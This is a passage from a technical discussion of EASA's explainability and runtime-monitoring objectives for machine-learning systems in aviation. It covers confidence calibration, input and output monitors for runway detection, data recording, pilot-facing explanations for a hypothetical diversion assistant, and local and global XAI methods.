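Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, make the same point using a forecaster who gives the average chance of rain every day. They therefore also measure sharpness, or how narrow the stated uncertainty is. Their network estimates each corner coordinate and gives a standard deviation for it. The training penalty rises when an estimate is many stated deviations from the true position, and also when the stated deviation is wider than it needs to be. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 95 percent of the true coordinates should lie within two stated deviations of the estimates, which engineers can check on test images.

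*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* applies conformal prediction to runway detection, which widens the predicted box by a margin. Engineers set the margin from the model's errors on held-out images so that the true runway lies inside the box a chosen share of the time. The margin can be a fixed number of pixels or a proportion of the box's size.

All these figures hold only for images like those the engineers used to set or check them. According to the 2025 study, a network may be highly confident and badly wrong on unfamiliar images. The confidence figure is therefore least dependable on the images for which people most need it, so the system needs another way to recognise that an image is unfamiliar.

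### Monitoring inputs and outputs

EXP-05 calls for checking that inputs stay within the ODD in both range and distribution. EXP-06 and EXP-07 call for checking that outputs stay within stated performance limits and that their confidence stays at the specified level, respectively.

Someone has to define the operational design domain (ODD) first. EASA distinguishes it from the operational domain of the whole system, which is less detailed. "Clear daylight" may be enough to describe the system's domain, but the network's ODD needs ranges for brightness and contrast. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, note that EASA does not specify how to derive the ODD from the operational domain. They propose a tabular format and a sequence of steps, and tried them on a collision avoidance system. They also warn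 that the car industry uses "ODD" for what EASA calls the operational domain.

Ranges are easier to monitor than distributions. Every image from a week of flying could fall within the permitted brightness range even if most were at the dark end, where the training set had few examples. Checking images one at a time would not reveal this, so the monitor needs a record of past images. Software can brighten a dark image to the expected average, but this does not remove the problem because it cannot restore detail that the camera never captured.

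Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) measured how well such monitors work on a runway detector in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. The position monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against a standard approach cone that reaches three nautical miles from the runway. The appearance monitor compared each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how much texture it has) and amount of edges with those of the training images. The internal monitor compared values near the network's output with those from correct detections in training. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which the network had seen before, and the detector was wrong on 20.2 percent of the images.

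| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected (% of all images) | Correct outputs rejected (% of all images) | Error rate among outputs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Position | 4.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Appearance | 4.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
| Internal | 4.0 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| All together | 9.7 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

The last column comes from dividing the published figures, and the results are discouraging. Together, the monitors caught 48 percent of the errors but also rejected 39 percent of the correct outputs. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught about 41 percent of the errors. The comparison slightly understates the position monitor's performance, because that monitor is supposed to reject images from outside the approach cone even when the network gets them right.

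The appearance monitor did better on images that the researchers deliberately degraded, though not consistently. With the mildest level of added noise, it caught nearly every error, but only because it rejected nearly every image. With a medium level of frosted blur, it caught only about 16 percent of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these still reject too much to be used in safety-critical systems.

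The known shape of a runway allows a sharper check on the outputs. In 2025, Valentin and colleagues adapted one from satellite navigation, where receivers use it to detect a faulty satellite signal. The system estimates the aircraft's position from the detected corners, calculates where the corners should appear from that position, and compares the two. Four corners supply eight coordinates, but position and orientation take only six numbers, so the coordinates can be checked against each other. If the mismatch is too large for the stated uncertainties, the system rejects the output. This should catch many cases of a single misplaced corner, but it would not catch a network that had outlined a parallel runway of the same size, because those four corners are consistent with each other.

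### Recording data

Under EXP-08, the applicant must also arrange to record the monitors' results. The operational data recorded under EXP-09 should be enough to explain the system's behaviour afterwards, including its interactions with the end user. Recording should start automatically, no later than the system itself, and continue for as long as the system operates, so that the record does not depend on anyone noticing a problem.

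For safety monitoring, the data should show the nature, time and size of each deviation from expected behaviour. They should also include the sequence of inputs and outputs during the deviation and, as far as possible, before it. Safety monitoring does not require a crash-protected recorder.

For accident investigation, an airborne system needs crashworthy memory, which should hold its contents for long periods without power. Investigators also need a way to find the memory in the wreckage and tools to convert the data into a readable form. EASA allows a single recorder to serve both purposes, and the recorder does not have to be part of the AI system.

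Recording the inputs takes a lot of storage when they are video. A 12-megapixel colour camera that takes ten frames a second would produce about 108 gigabytes of uncompressed images in a five-minute approach. Compression would reduce this, but it usually alters the pixels. Cima and colleagues observe that some errors are isolated quirks, where changing a single pixel might be enough to correct the output. An investigator who reran the network on compressed images might therefore get a correct output where the original image had produced a wrong one, and be unable to reproduce the recorded error. EASA's text sets no frame rate or image quality, so an applicant who compresses the video should at least check that the network gives the same outputs on the compressed images.

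### Why confidence figures and recorders count as explainability

A stated confidence of 0.62 indicates only how often outputs of that kind are right, and a recording preserves only what happened, so neither explains why the network put a corner in a particular place.

EASA does not directly justify putting them under explainability, but its text suggests some reasons. EASA says the results of ODD monitoring may contribute to explanations for end users, and it expects explanations to include confidence "as needed". EXP-09 calls for data needed to explain behaviour after the event, so a recorder supplies material from which an investigator must still work out an explanation.

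Monitors can explain the behavior of the system, though not of the network inside it. If the runway guidance disappears because confidence fell below a threshold, the low confidence is the actual reason for the blank display. But an engineer learns almost nothing from the monitor about why the confidence was low.

EASA is not alone in using the term broadly. CoDANN II cites a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that lists four principles of explainable AI. One, "knowledge limits", is that a system should operate only in the conditions it was designed for or when it is confident enough. But CoDANN II deals with uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs mainly in its chapter on safety assessment, where they seem to fit better. Grouping them under explainability matters because six of the nine objectives concern confidence, monitors and records. An applicant could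 do excellent work on all six, document a few weak methods under EXP-03, and still not know whether the network relies on hangars.

### Whether approval requires insight into the model

EASA calls learning assurance a prerequisite for explainability. This makes more sense as a rule about evidence than as a rule about the order of work, which would be too strict. A good explanation cannot make up for badly chosen data or poor test results, but explainability methods are useful before learning assurance is complete. For example, an engineer who generates an image full of hangars from a half-finished network will collect different training data. EASA expects explainability methods to support learning assurance, and CoDANN II places them inside that process, at the step that independently verifies the data and the training.

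It is more controversial whether learning assurance could be enough without any insight into the network. Cima and colleagues come close to saying that it could. They argue that controlled data, a documented training process and a mathematical bound on errors already amount to an explanation of the whole model, at least for readers who can follow the statistics. The bound has the form

average error in operation < average error measured in development + ε

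where ε shrinks as the data set grows. They compare this favourably with human decisions. Nobody can give a full account of how a pilot's brain reaches a decision, yet authorities license pilots on the strength of training and tests. On this view, explanation methods have a supporting role, mainly in checking that the data match the conditions of operation and in studying individual failures.

Aviation has a partial precedent in ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that takes its advice from large precalculated tables. The 2025 study by Valentin and colleagues describes black-box failure analysis as an important part of the safety case for ACAS X. In this analysis, engineers run many simulated flights to find failures and estimate how often they occur, without examining the system's internal workings. The precedent supports statistical testing in general better than it supports statistical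 testing of runway detection, because simulation can cover encounters between aircraft far more thoroughly than it can cover images. A modest set of numbers, such as distance and closing speed, describes an encounter between two aircraft, whereas a colour image 512 pixels square contains 786,432 numbers.

The bound also assumes that the development data are independent samples of operating conditions. Images of the same runway are so alike that the effective sample size is closer to the number of runways than to the number of images. Dario and colleagues had 2,212 test images but only 79 runways. Even if the runways were a random sample and the detector had succeeded at every one, the result would show with 95 percent confidence only that it fails at fewer than about 4 percent of runways. The target for hazardous failures on large aeroplanes is about one per ten million flight hours.

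A larger test set would give better statistics, but it would not help with a condition that nobody thought of. CoDANN II discusses the folk tale of a tank detector that had learned to tell the time of day instead. It argues that properly planned data would have included pictures with and without tanks at every hour, but planners would do this only if they thought of the time of day. Similarly, engineers who know to balance hangars across the data have already solved most of the hangar problem. The best argument for looking inside the network is that doing so can reveal a cue that nobody had listed.

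Some engineers would accept that the network will sometimes fail and surround it with simpler software, which is another way to do without insight into the network. A 2017 ASTM International standard describes this approach for unmanned aircraft. A monitor checks a complex function and, if safety falls below a set level, hands control to a simple backup. CoDANN II gives the example of an aircraft that taxis along a centreline using a neural network and stops if GPS and inertial navigation show it too far off course.

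Cima and colleagues doubt that this can work in general. A taxiing aircraft can brake, but many systems have no such simple safe state. A monitor that recognised every error might have to be as complex as the network, in which case it would be better to put the effort into the network. Even a perfect monitor would guarantee only that failures are detected, not that the function works. Daedalean has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it develops neural networks for aircraft, but the rejection rates that Dario's group later measured support it.

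The landing aid is an easier case than most, because its backup is a pilot who can see the runway and land by eye. Test results and a decent monitor could probably provide most of the justification for approving it, but they would provide much less for a system that lands the aircraft itself in fog.

EASA does not say how much transparency a neural network needs. The available methods are too weak to justify approval by themselves, so for now they are most useful for deciding what to test. If a generated image is full of hangars, the engineers know to collect approaches to airfields that have none, and the certifier can then ask for the error rate on those.

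## Explaining a result to pilots and controllers

Pilots and controllers never see most of that evidence. They see an output, such as a recommended airport, and need to know in time whether to act on it. EASA sets ten objectives for explaining outputs to end users, numbered EXP-10 to EXP-19. Under EXP-10, the applicant works out what explanation is needed for each output that bears on the end user's tasks. For example, a recommended airport needs reasons, while the flight time next to it may need only the wind assumed in calculating it.

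Applicants define these tasks broadly, at the level where the person and the system interact. For example, "choose a diversion airport" is one task, so the dozens of calculations behind the recommendation don't each need an explanation.

### Five attributes and the questions they raise

EASA accepts that explainability is too abstract to measure directly and proposes breaking it down into five more concrete attributes, each with a question for the designer to answer.

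| Attribute | Objectives | Question for the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | EXP-11 | Will the end user read it correctly in the middle of the task? |
| Relevance | EXP-12 | Can the end user judge from it whether the output suits the situation? |
| Level of abstraction | EXP-13, EXP-14 | How much detail can this person take in now, and who can change the amount? |
| Timeliness | EXP-15, EXP-16 | When does the end user need it, and can they ask for more? |
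| Validity | EXP-17 | Is this the real reason for the output? |

Understandability concerns the wording and display of an explanation. For example, the message "Airport unsuitable: wind" isn't understandable if the pilot can't tell whether the wind rules out the runway or makes the flight there too long.

An explanation is relevant if the receiver can use it to assess whether the decision or action is appropriate, so it must help a pilot reject a bad recommendation. "Runway 2,400 metres" is relevant because a pilot who knows that half the runway is closed for repairs can use it to reject the recommendation. "Best overall score" is clear and may well be true, but it gives the pilot nothing to check.

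EASA calls the amount of detail in an explanation its "level of abstraction". It depends on the task, the situation, the end user's expertise and their general trust in the system. A novice may need advice and background that an experienced pilot would find a nuisance.

In a single sentence on validity, EASA says the applicant should ensure that each explanation is valid, but it doesn't define the word or offer a means of compliance. "Valid" most naturally means that the stated reason is the one that produced the output. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which concerns AI agents that control simulated traffic in a digital copy of UK airspace, would draw this evidence from people's assessments of the agents' planning. Controllers can judge whether a reason makes sense, but the agent may have used a different one.

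### What flight-deck rules already cover

Much of this is familiar to aircraft manufacturers. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* includes CS 25.1302, a rule for large aeroplanes, along with its guidance. The rule requires information for the crew to be in "a clear and unambiguous form", with a resolution and precision that suit the task. Crews must be able to use this information in a way that fits the urgency of their tasks. The equipment must also behave predictably and let the crew intervene. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, has a nearly identical rule.

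EXP-11 repeats the wording in CS 25.1302 about clear and unambiguous form. EXP-13 treats detail roughly as CS 25.1302 treats precision, and EXP-15 also covers urgency. But CS 25.1302 does not require a system to give reasons for what it does. Conventional equipment seldom needs to, because trained pilots can usually work out why a predictable system did something. They can't do that with a ranking that a model has learned from thousands of past flights. The main additions are therefore EXP-12 and EXP-17, under which end users get valid reasons that they can judge.

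This helps explain why EASA asks for nothing extra at Level 1A. Its examples for that level are a cockpit display that detects other traffic better and a tool that helps controllers check an aircraft's climb for conflicts. In both cases, people use the information as they did before.

The argument is weaker for controllers than for pilots. EASA notes that the main EU regulation on air traffic management has no human factors requirements for equipment design, and EASA refers applicants to guidance from Eurocontrol and SESAR, the European air traffic research programme. A Level 1A tool in a control room could therefore face much lighter requirements than one in a cockpit. National rules may fill some of the gap. For the UK agents, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* relies on CAP 670, the British safety requirements for air traffic services.

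### How the need changes with AI level

These objectives begin to apply at Level 1B, and a system can easily cross into it from Level 1A. Sorting airports by distance is Level 1A because it only organises information, but recommending one of them is Level 1B. Even suggesting a radio frequency that the pilot can accept or amend counts as Level 1B, since accepting and amending are two alternatives. If in doubt, the applicant should assume the higher level.

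The scope of these objectives can look odd, since they cover a radio frequency suggestion but not the landing aid. EXP-10 partly addresses this by letting an applicant conclude that the frequency needs only a word or two of explanation. But no provision applies the objectives to a Level 1A system on the grounds that its failure would be dangerous.

At Level 2A, the pilot checks the system's work. If the system sets up the aircraft for landing, for example, the pilot needs feedback on what it has done and is about to do.

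At Level 2B, where EASA's example is a virtual co-pilot, the system and the pilot have to be able to explain their reasoning to each other, which a fixed list of messages could hardly support. In complex situations, the system should be able to identify a poor strategy, give reasons for a better one and handle a rejection from the pilot. When something has gone wrong, it should give the pilot its diagnosis, the root cause, its plan and the likely consequences, and take account of the pilot's counterarguments.

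Level 3A may be the hardest case. A person on the ground who oversees several drones steps in only when needed, so they lack the background that a pilot would have picked up over the previous hour. The explanation has to supply that background quickly enough for an override to be useful. EASA expects some "appropriate level of explanation or information" here, but Issue 02 does not go into detail. The requirement does not apply at Level 3B because there is no end user.

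### What an explanation can contain

EASA lists six kinds of content that might make an explanation relevant. For an assistant that recommends diversion airports, they could look like this:

- **Goal:** land as soon as possible, or cause the least disruption to passengers.
- **Training context** ("historical perspectives"): the assistant learned from airliner flights in Europe.
- **Usual reasoning:** it first removes airports with too little runway, then ranks the rest, giving most weight to flying time.
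- **Contextual elements:** it took account of a sick passenger and a closed taxiway.
- **Trade-offs** ("strategic aspects"): it accepted ten more minutes of flying for better weather.
- **Data sources:** the weather came from the 14:00 forecast, not the aircraft's radar.

These are examples, and a message with all six would usually be too long. The goal is probably the most useful one to include, because a recommendation that serves the wrong goal is wrong even if the rest of the reasoning is good. If the assistant is still optimizing for fuel savings when there is a fire on board, the pilot needs to know that first. Sources matter most when there are two pilots. EASA gives the example of two people who assess the weather from different data and may not notice the difference until they disagree.

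Trade-offs may be the most sensitive item for the airline. If the airline's preference for a cheaper airport affected the ranking, it may not want to show this to the crew, but the captain is responsible for the decision and should see it.

The list does not directly cover what would have changed the result, which is often what people want to know. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* includes this in its sample explanation for a controller. In the example, the agent turned aircraft A right because A would otherwise have come too close to aircraft B, and the agent would not have turned A if B had been 10 flight levels higher. Ten flight levels are 1,000 feet, the usual minimum vertical distance between aircraft, so a controller can see at once that the reason makes sense.

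### When to give it

EASA's guidance on when to give explanations starts before the flight. Learning how a system works during training helps pilots interpret its behaviour later, which EASA calls "latent explainability". This knowledge can include the airline's own settings. A pilot who knows that the airline has set the assistant to favour airports with company mechanics will be less puzzled when it recommends an airport that isn't the nearest.

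Latent explanations need no display space or reading time, but the pilot has to supply the reason and may supply the wrong one. If the assistant passes over the nearer airport because of an error in its runway data, the pilot may assume the mechanics were the reason and accept the choice as reasonable. EXP-17 does not prevent this, because it covers only the explanation that the applicant has specified.

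In its guidance on CS 25.1302, EASA notes that some designs known to contribute to crew error were accepted on the grounds that training or procedures would compensate for them. It now considers this reasoning often inappropriate. By the same logic, an applicant shouldn't be able to rely on extra training to make up for a confusing display.

During the flight, the right moment depends on what the information is for:

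- **Before an action**, if the result affects how the crew flies. A system that can lower the undercarriage should inform the crew first, because the wheels change the aircraft's performance. Advance notice also avoids startling people.
- **During an action**, for strategic information with a long-term effect on the flight.
- **After an action**, if there was no time earlier, if the applicant has a good reason for the delay, if the end user asks, or if the explanation is meant to reinforce trust and bring the user up to date.

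EXP-16 adds that end users should be able to request an explanation, or more detail on one.

These rules can conflict. A turn to avoid another aircraft in the next ten seconds is tactical, and EASA wants tactical information to be given beforehand. The turn is also time-critical, and EASA sees no need for or benefit from a real-time explanation in time-critical situations. Yet the guidance on detail calls for concise explanations in those situations, which implies that there should be some.

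These statements are easiest to reconcile if the timing of an explanation depends on who makes the decision. If the system turns the aircraft, the crew needs to know that it is turning but can learn why later. If the pilot decides, the system has to give its reasons with the recommendation, because they can't affect the choice afterwards. Most of the timing guidance covers decisions and actions "taken by the AI-based system", so it fits Level 2 better than Level 1B.

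### A diversion assistant at three moments

EASA mentions a diversion assistant as an example of Level 1B but does not say how it would word its explanations. In this hypothetical example, the assistant recommends an airport to the two pilots of an airliner, who make the choice and fly the aircraft. The airports, Alder, Birch and Cedar, are fictional.

The aircraft is in quiet cruise, two hours from a destination where fog is forming. The assistant displays this:

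> Alder is the recommended alternate if fog closes the destination. The aim is to keep full fuel reserves and get passengers onward tonight. Birch is 20 minutes closer, but storms are forecast there for when you would arrive. Alder has company mechanics, but it would rank first without them. The forecast was issued at 14:00. Confidence is high.

At 240 words a minute, the pilots can read this message in about 12 seconds. They have little else to do, so it can include the goal, the main alternative, the airline's preference and the source. Each gives them something to check. If another crew has just reported that the storms near Birch are breaking up, the pilots have grounds to disagree. Nothing is urgent, so the message can appear on a page that they open when they want it.

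The claim about the mechanics is also easy to validate, because engineers can rerun the ranking with the preference switched off. "Confidence: high", which would come from the measurements required by EXP-04, is the weakest part, because it means little unless the pilots learned in training how often a "high" recommendation is right.

An hour later, smoke enters the cabin. The pilots have about a minute to choose where to go:

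> Land soonest: BIRCH, 12 min. Storms gone. Cedar, 8 min: runway too short.

This message takes about three seconds to read. The first two words give the goal, which has changed since the last message. The rest answers the two objections the pilots are likely to raise, that Birch had storms when they last looked and that Cedar is closer on the map. The message can omit everything else. The layout should be the one the pilots practised with in the simulator, because a new format would slow them down.

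Validity matters more here than in cruise because the pilots have no time to investigate. Suppose the assistant ruled out Cedar because it had no fire service, but gave a different reason. With smoke in the cabin, the pilots might gladly do without fire service to be on the ground four minutes sooner, but the false reason would keep them from knowing they had that option.

After landing, the captain asks for the full explanation:

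> When you selected SMOKE at 15:32, the aim changed to the earliest safe landing and company preferences no longer counted. Seven airports were in range. Four, including Cedar, had too little runway for your weight on a wet surface. Birch was the closest of the other three. According to the 15:20 report, the storms were 30 km past Birch and moving away. On a dry runway, Cedar would have ranked first.

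The explanation can now be detailed because the pilots no longer have to decide. They can judge whether the advice was sound and remember how the assistant behaves, which adds to their latent explainability for the next flight. The system should build this explanation from the data it had at 15:32, because using later weather reports might produce a better reason than the one it acted on.

The last sentence also exposes a flaw in the emergency message. Cedar's runway was too short only if it was wet, and the pilots might have heard from another aircraft that it was dry. Adding "if wet" to "Runway too short" would have let them catch the mistake. A designer is unlikely to notice this flaw without taking pilots through cases where the assistant is wrong.

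### When conditions leave the ODD

EXP-18 and EXP-19 deal with what happens when the monitors find a problem. End users should learn of unsafe operating conditions in time to correct them, and their training should include procedures for what the monitors may report. Suppose the assistant's ODD requires weather reports less than two hours old, and the aircraft enters a region where the reports have stopped. The pilots should see something like this:

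> No diversion advice: local weather reports over 2 hours old. Use the alternates in your flight plan.

The message "Input outside ODD" would be true but would not help the pilots much. CS 25.1322, the rule on crew alerts, which appears in EASA's *CS 25.1321 Arrangement and visibility*, requires alerts to give the crew the information they need to identify the condition and work out what to do. The old recommendation should also disappear from the display, or a hurried pilot may follow it.

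Alerts must go away when the condition ends. If the age of the weather reports hovers around two hours, the message could flash on and off, so the designer might wait until the reports are clearly recent again before restoring the advice. EASA also ranks alerts by how urgently the crew has to notice and respond. Losing the assistant is a minor inconvenience in quiet cruise but deserves a more prominent alert when there is smoke in the cabin, even though the monitor has detected the same thing.

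Low confidence inside the ODD needs different treatment from operation outside it. Low confidence may only mean that two airports are almost equally good, in which case the assistant can show both and let the pilots choose. Outside the ODD, no testing supports the ranking. Pilots who have not learned the difference may switch off an assistant that has low confidence inside its ODD, or keep following one that is operating outside it.

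### Explanation and trust

EASA cautions that explanation is only one of many influences on trust. Others include the end user's earlier experience with the system, how mature and predictable it is, and how well the interaction works. If the interaction is poor enough, people may turn the system off.

A good explanation can also lower trust, and sometimes should, even when the system is working as designed. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers who could see which aircraft an agent treated as relevant realised that it was overcautious, because it was guarding against one aircraft closing on another at only 12 knots.

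In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) warned that people may trust a system's outputs too much as well as too little. An applicant who judged explanations by how much they increased trust would favour persuasive ones. A better test is whether pilots accept good recommendations and reject bad ones.

Part of EXP-13 is worrying. EASA observes that people who trust a system may accept less detail, while those who don't may ask for more. That is plausible, but a display designed on this basis would give the least information to overconfident pilots, who are the least likely to notice a bad recommendation. Trust could reasonably affect how much background a pilot sees, but the display should show every pilot that Cedar's runway is too short only when wet.

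### Who decides how much detail

Detailed explanations help people understand, but reading them takes attention that a busy pilot may not have. Very short explanations can leave the pilot unsure of what the system is doing. EASA calls for a trade-off between detail and brevity but sets no limit on words or reading time.

Under EXP-13 and EXP-15, the applicant makes the first decision about how detailed explanations should be and when to give them. Another objective is for applicants to involve end-user representatives in planning, design and validation. This helps, although pilots who volunteer may be more interested in the technology than most of their colleagues.

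EASA describes three ways to set the level of detail in an explanation. The designer can choose a default, end users can set their own preference, or the system can adapt to the situation within limits fixed by the design. EXP-14 supports letting users choose, but only "where a customisation capability is available", so an applicant can avoid having to meet it by not offering customisation.

Default and user-chosen levels of detail both have drawbacks. A default suits the typical user the designer had in mind, but may not suit others. A pilot who sets a preference at the gate, with time to spare, may choose far more detail than they can use in an emergency. Separate settings could also show two pilots in the same cockpit different reasons for the same recommendation, although EASA wants crews to work from the same information.

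Automatic adaptation deals with the emergency best, but the system has to detect when the crew is busy. If it gets this wrong, the display may remove a detail just as a pilot is looking for it. That would be hard to reconcile with the older rule that equipment should behave predictably.

A sensible compromise is for the designer to fix a short core message for each kind of situation and let pilots control the rest. This would also make certification easier, because a certifier can have crews try a handful of fixed messages in a simulator. If the display can adapt in hundreds of ways, some crew will eventually face an emergency with a version that nobody has tried.

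## How the two meanings relate to global, local and post-hoc explanation

Machine learning researchers usually sort explanations by scope and by how they are produced. A global explanation covers a whole model, and a local one covers a single output. An intrinsic explanation comes from a model simple enough to follow, while a post-hoc one comes from a separate method that engineers apply after training. EASA sorts explanations mainly by audience. Applicants have to use both sets of terms, because EASA's objectives refer to audiences and the methods for meeting those objectives come from the research literature.

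### EASA's mapping

In its guidance on EXP-03, the objective for choosing explanation methods, EASA labels explanations of the trained component (item level) "a priori/global" and explanations of its outputs (output level) "post hoc/a posteriori/local". Item-level explanations are mainly for people who do development and post-operation work. Output-level explanations could be useful to everyone, including end users, because they can be simple enough for people who know nothing about machine learning. EASA wants applicants to make clear which kind they are providing and what it has to achieve.

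Cima and colleagues introduced the same pairs of labels in CoDANN II. They avoided "local" because it might suggest that an explanation is minor, and "a posteriori" because people in aviation might take it to mean "after the flight". Issue 02 has the labels but not this warning. Readers therefore have to distinguish "post-ops", which means after operations, from "a posteriori", which means after an output, and "post-hoc", which researchers use to mean after training. A saliency map that appears on a cockpit display within a second is post-hoc in the research sense, even though it appears during the flight.

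### What is explained and how

The labels also describe two separate properties of an explanation. "Global" and "local" describe whether it covers the whole model or one output, while "post-hoc" means that it is produced afterwards rather than read from the model itself.

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. Global interpretability means knowing general patterns, such as which features govern galaxy formation. Local interpretability means knowing the reasons for a specific decision, such as the rejection of a loan application. The global and local definitions do not depend on how people obtain this knowledge.

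*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes transparency, or understanding how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which extracts further information from a trained model but often does not show how it works. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes an explanation, in the most common usage, as a second model that should replicate most of the behaviour of an opaque one. An inherently interpretable model provides its own explanation. Rudin's description fits a simplified copy of a network better than it fits a saliency map, which does not reproduce the network's outputs.

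*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy for medical imaging that classifies methods by stage (intrinsic or post-hoc), by scope (local, regional or global), and by whether they depend on the type of model. It treats these axes as independent but finds that most methods in the field are both post-hoc and local. EASA's pairing may reflect a similar pattern in the methods that engineers use on images. It works as a description of common practice but not as a definition.

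All four combinations exist:

| | Read from the model (intrinsic) | Produced by a separate method (post-hoc) |
|---|---|---|
| **Whole model (global)** | A small decision tree | A small tree that imitates a neural network |
| **One output (local)** | One path through the small tree | A saliency map for one image |

Suppose a diversion assistant uses a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on runway length, fuel and crosswind. If the tree has eight endpoints, a certifier can read all of it in a few minutes and know how the assistant will treat any airport. For one airport, a pilot needs only the path the assistant followed. It might show that the runway is long enough and the fuel is sufficient, but the assistant rejected the airport because the crosswind is over the limit. This path is a local explanation that doesn't require a separate method to produce.

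Suppose the assistant uses a neural network. Engineers could run the network on 10,000 past flights and train a small tree to give the same answers. This surrogate tree would be a global explanation, and also a post-hoc one because the network does not use the tree. *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025) includes such compact trees in its examples of global interpretability. Under EASA's labels, the surrogate tree would be "a priori" because it describes the item, while the path through the original tree would be "post hoc" because it concerns an output.

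The same model can also be intrinsically interpretable for a single output but need post-hoc explanation as a whole. A decision tree with 20 levels of tests can have more than a million endpoints, but each output depends on only 20 tests. An investigator could follow one path in a minute, but nobody could take in the whole tree. Lipton observes that the size of a tree can grow much faster than the length of its paths, and concludes that being a tree is not enough to make a model intrinsically interpretable. Some researchers therefore limit the depth of their trees, as in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026). *ReasonX* (2026) instead applies post-hoc explanation to decision trees, because they are often too large for people to understand directly.

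EASA's examples of item-level methods don't fit the "a priori" label well. Engineers need a trained network and a separate procedure to generate an image that strongly activates part of the network, or to find existing images that do. Lipton lists this sort of visualisation under post-hoc interpretation. In one of Lipton's examples, researchers altered images to increase the activity of chosen nodes in a network, and dog faces appeared throughout the images, probably because the training set contained many animals.

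Filter visualisation is closer to a true exception, since the pictures show the network's actual weights, but classifications differ even here. *The Role of XAI in Transforming Aeronautics and Aerospace Systems* (Cantero, Galafate and colleagues, 2024) lists a model's internal parts, including the weights of a linear model, under post-hoc techniques, though many people would regard those weights as the standard example of something that needs no extra method. Lipton concedes that the division between transparency and post-hoc explanation is "not absolute". A certifier will learn more from a description of what the engineers did than from either label.

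Cima and colleagues, who saw filter pictures and generated images mainly as sanity checks, doubted that they explain the whole model at all.

### How the main local methods work

Most methods that researchers recommend for opaque models explain one output at a time. Common examples are gradient saliency, LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals.

Gradient saliency measures how sensitive an output is to each part of the input:

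sᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|, calculated at x = x₀

Here f is the output, xᵢ is one part of the input, such as the brightness of a pixel, and x₀ is the input that the engineers want to explain. For the landing aid, f could be the horizontal position of one runway corner. The software calculates the slope for every pixel in a single backward pass through the network. Engineers use the same technique to adjust the network's weights in training. A saliency map shows the pixels with the steepest slopes as bright spots. If the pixels on a hangar are bright in the map, slight changes to them would move the predicted corner.

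The map holds only for that image. As Lipton points out, moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

Engineers can also make a saliency map by sliding a plain patch across the image and recording how much the output changes at each position. In an example from Cima and colleagues, an aircraft detector's confidence score for a helicopter was 0.99 with the patch in one position and 0.91 in another, so the area covered in the second position evidently mattered more. This method requires only the ability to run the network, so a certifier could use it on a finished product without seeing the weights. However, the training data may never have included a plain rectangle in the middle of a runway, and the output may change for that reason alone.

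LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input. It looks for the simple model g with the lowest value of

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

L measures how badly g reproduces the network f, π gives more weight to points close to the input, and Ω penalizes complexity, such as the number of inputs g uses. In practice, the software makes many variations of the input, runs the network on each, and fits a linear model to the results.

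Engineers would learn little from changing single pixels in an image, so the software divides the image into patches of connected pixels and greys out different combinations. Fifty patches allow about a million billion combinations, so the software tries only a small sample. It then gives each patch a coefficient that shows how much the patch's presence raises or lowers the output. LIME's developers demonstrated it on the wolf and dog classifier that relied on snow. When the classifier mistook a husky for a wolf, the explanation highlighted the snow around the animal.

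Cima and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off in this approach. A simple model can approximate the network closely in a small region or loosely in a large one, but approximating it closely in a large region usually requires a more complex model.

Shapley values come from the part of game theory that deals with cooperation, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it. Here the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the difference between this output and the average output. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) gives the formula for the share of input j, which in slightly simpler notation is

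φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that excludes j. There are n inputs in total and |S| in the set, and v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The difference in the last bracket is the change in expected output when j is added to S. The fraction weights these changes so that φⱼ is the average change from adding j over every possible order of revealing the inputs.

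When inputs interact, the effect assigned to each depends on the order in which they are changed. Suppose an assistant takes one point off an airport's score only if the runway is both short and wet. Changing a long, dry runway to a short one leaves the score unchanged, and then making it wet lowers the score by one point. In the opposite order, the change to a short runway lowers the score. Averaging the two orders gives each input −0.5. These shares add up to the right total, but they do not show that the whole penalty would vanish on a dry runway, which is what the pilots needed to know about Cedar.

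Three inputs can come in six orders, so the values are easy to calculate by hand. Thirty inputs form more than a billion sets, so software for opaque models generally has to estimate the values. The best-known method is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations).

A counterfactual shows what would have had to be different for the result to change. The usual aim is to find the smallest such change:

the input x that minimises d(x, x₀), where the decision at x differs from the decision at x₀

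The distance d is hard to choose because someone has to decide whether 5 more knots of crosswind is a larger or smaller change than 200 fewer metres of runway. The designer should also exclude changes that cannot happen. A pilot gains little from learning that an airport would have been suitable with a longer runway, but can use the information that it would be suitable if the wind dropped.

### One recommendation, several explanations

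Suppose a simplified diversion assistant scores each airport with a formula:

score = 2a + b − 3c

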